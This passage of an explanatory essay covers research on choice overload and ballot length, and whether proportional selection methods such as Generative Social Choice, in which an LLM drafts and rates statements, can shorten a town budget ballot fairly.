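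Later results were much less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost zero (d = 0.02). An attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket had found no overload, and journals appeared somewhat more likely to publish studies that found it. People who already had clear preferences or knew the subject well tended to benefit from more choice.

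*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) drew on 99 results with 7,202 participants and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people mainly wanted to save effort. After accounting for these four factors, it found a significant overall effect. Scheibehenne and colleagues, by contrast, had been unable to identify any conditions that were sufficient to produce overload.

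Both analyses suggest that clear preferences protect people. The thirty residents who want a tax rebate can look for the statement that offers one and ignore the rest. A resident with no firm view who reads 20 similar paragraphs about an unfamiliar budget after work may meet all four conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified. Undecided residents are also the most likely to settle a close vote.

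Choosing jam is very different from voting on a budget, but there is also evidence from elections. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared votes on the same contest in places where it appeared higher or lower on the ballot, depending on the number of local issues. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to skip the contest or take a shortcut, such as choosing the status quo or the first candidate listed. The researchers estimate that without choice fatigue there would have been 8 percent fewer abstentions, and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

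Those votes took place in San Diego, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Long Ballot Blues*, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But *Less is more*, a survey experiment by Cunow, Desposato and colleagues, found a similar problem. People choosing among many candidates learned less about them, relied more on meaningless cues and made more voting errors than people choosing among a few.

A long ballot can therefore favour one side. If the town will save the $1 million unless residents approve a project, tired voters may leave the money unspent. Someone who opposes all the projects could exploit this by paying for extra advocates to lengthen the ballot.

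### Who shortens the list?

A shorter list would help, but whoever shortens it gains the agenda control that competition was supposed to limit. Suppose two of the five advocates argue for the roads, two for the library and one for the rebate. Of 300 residents, 150 approve of all eight statements about the roads, 120 of all eight about the library, and 30 of all four about the rebate. An official asked to pick the best five of the 20 statements could leave out the rebate entirely.

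Replacing the official with a vote wouldn't necessarily help. The five statements with the most approvals would all be about the roads. The rebate's advocate and both of the library's would have competed without getting their proposals in front of voters.

Proportional selection tries to solve this by giving every large enough group a share of the list. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method in which an LLM writes statements and predicts how well each one captures each person's view. With five statements for 300 residents, each statement should represent 60 people. The LLM first looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 60, judged by the group's least satisfied member. The method assigns that statement to the 60 people who like it most and sets them aside. It then repeats the process with the remaining 240, and so on until everyone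 has a statement.

If the LLM did both jobs perfectly, the list would have a property called balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents about n/k people. The property guarantees that no group of at least n/k people is ignored, which means that if all of them rate their assigned statement below some level, say 4 out of 5, there is no possible statement that all of them would rate at or above that level.

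If 60 library supporters would all give some statement a 4, they can't all end up with statements they rate lower. This guarantee covers any statement someone could write, including ones no advocate proposed. But it is met if just one of the 60 gets a statement they rate 4 or higher, so the other 59 could all get statements they rate lower.

In a trial, Fish and colleagues used the method to turn 100 people's opinions on abortion policy into five statements. They then matched the statements to equal-sized groups within a new sample of 100 US residents. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a strong result for five statements, though views on abortion may be easier to summarise than 300 ideas about a surplus.

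### What proportional selection leaves open

Someone still has to decide how long the list should be, and this determines which groups the guarantee protects. With five statements, a group needs 60 members to be guaranteed one, so the 30 rebate supporters are not protected. With ten, a group needs only 30, and in this example the roads would get five statements, the library four and the rebate one. An organiser could exclude the rebate just by asking for a shorter list. Fish and colleagues suggest that, where the length is flexible, the organiser could produce lists of several lengths and choose the one that fits people's views best, but someone would then have to decide how to measure fit.

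A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. A tenth of the residents can then claim a tenth of the words. On a 100-word list, the thirty rebate supporters would have a claim to ten words, if they could agree on a statement that short. Ten words would be enough to name the option but hardly enough to argue for it.

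Proportional space is also only one idea of fairness. Boehmer and colleagues argue that if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, giving both opinions equal space could be highly misleading, since it would hide how many people held each. That makes sense for a summary of what residents think. But in a debate about which project is better, an argument may deserve a full hearing even if only one person has thought of it.

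Other selection rules build in other ideas of fairness. X's Community Notes selects texts that people on both sides find helpful, so its rule might reject a statement that represents one faction perfectly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues more generally that such tools enforce a certain account of representation. Choosing the rule is therefore a political decision, which residents should be able to make before they know which statements each rule would select.

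The LLM will also make mistakes when it writes statements and predicts ratings. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow. A group may need more members to have a claim, or may have to accept a statement that suits it somewhat less well. The method works without anyone knowing how large the errors are, so to find out, the town would have to ask a sample of residents to rate some statements themselves.

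Using one LLM to write the whole list would also return the power over framing to a single drafter. The town could instead apply the proportional rule to the 20 statements that the advocates wrote. Each resident could rate a few of them, and a model could predict the other ratings. The guarantee would cover only those 20 statements. But the advocates would keep control of their wording, and no official would choose which statements reached the ballot.
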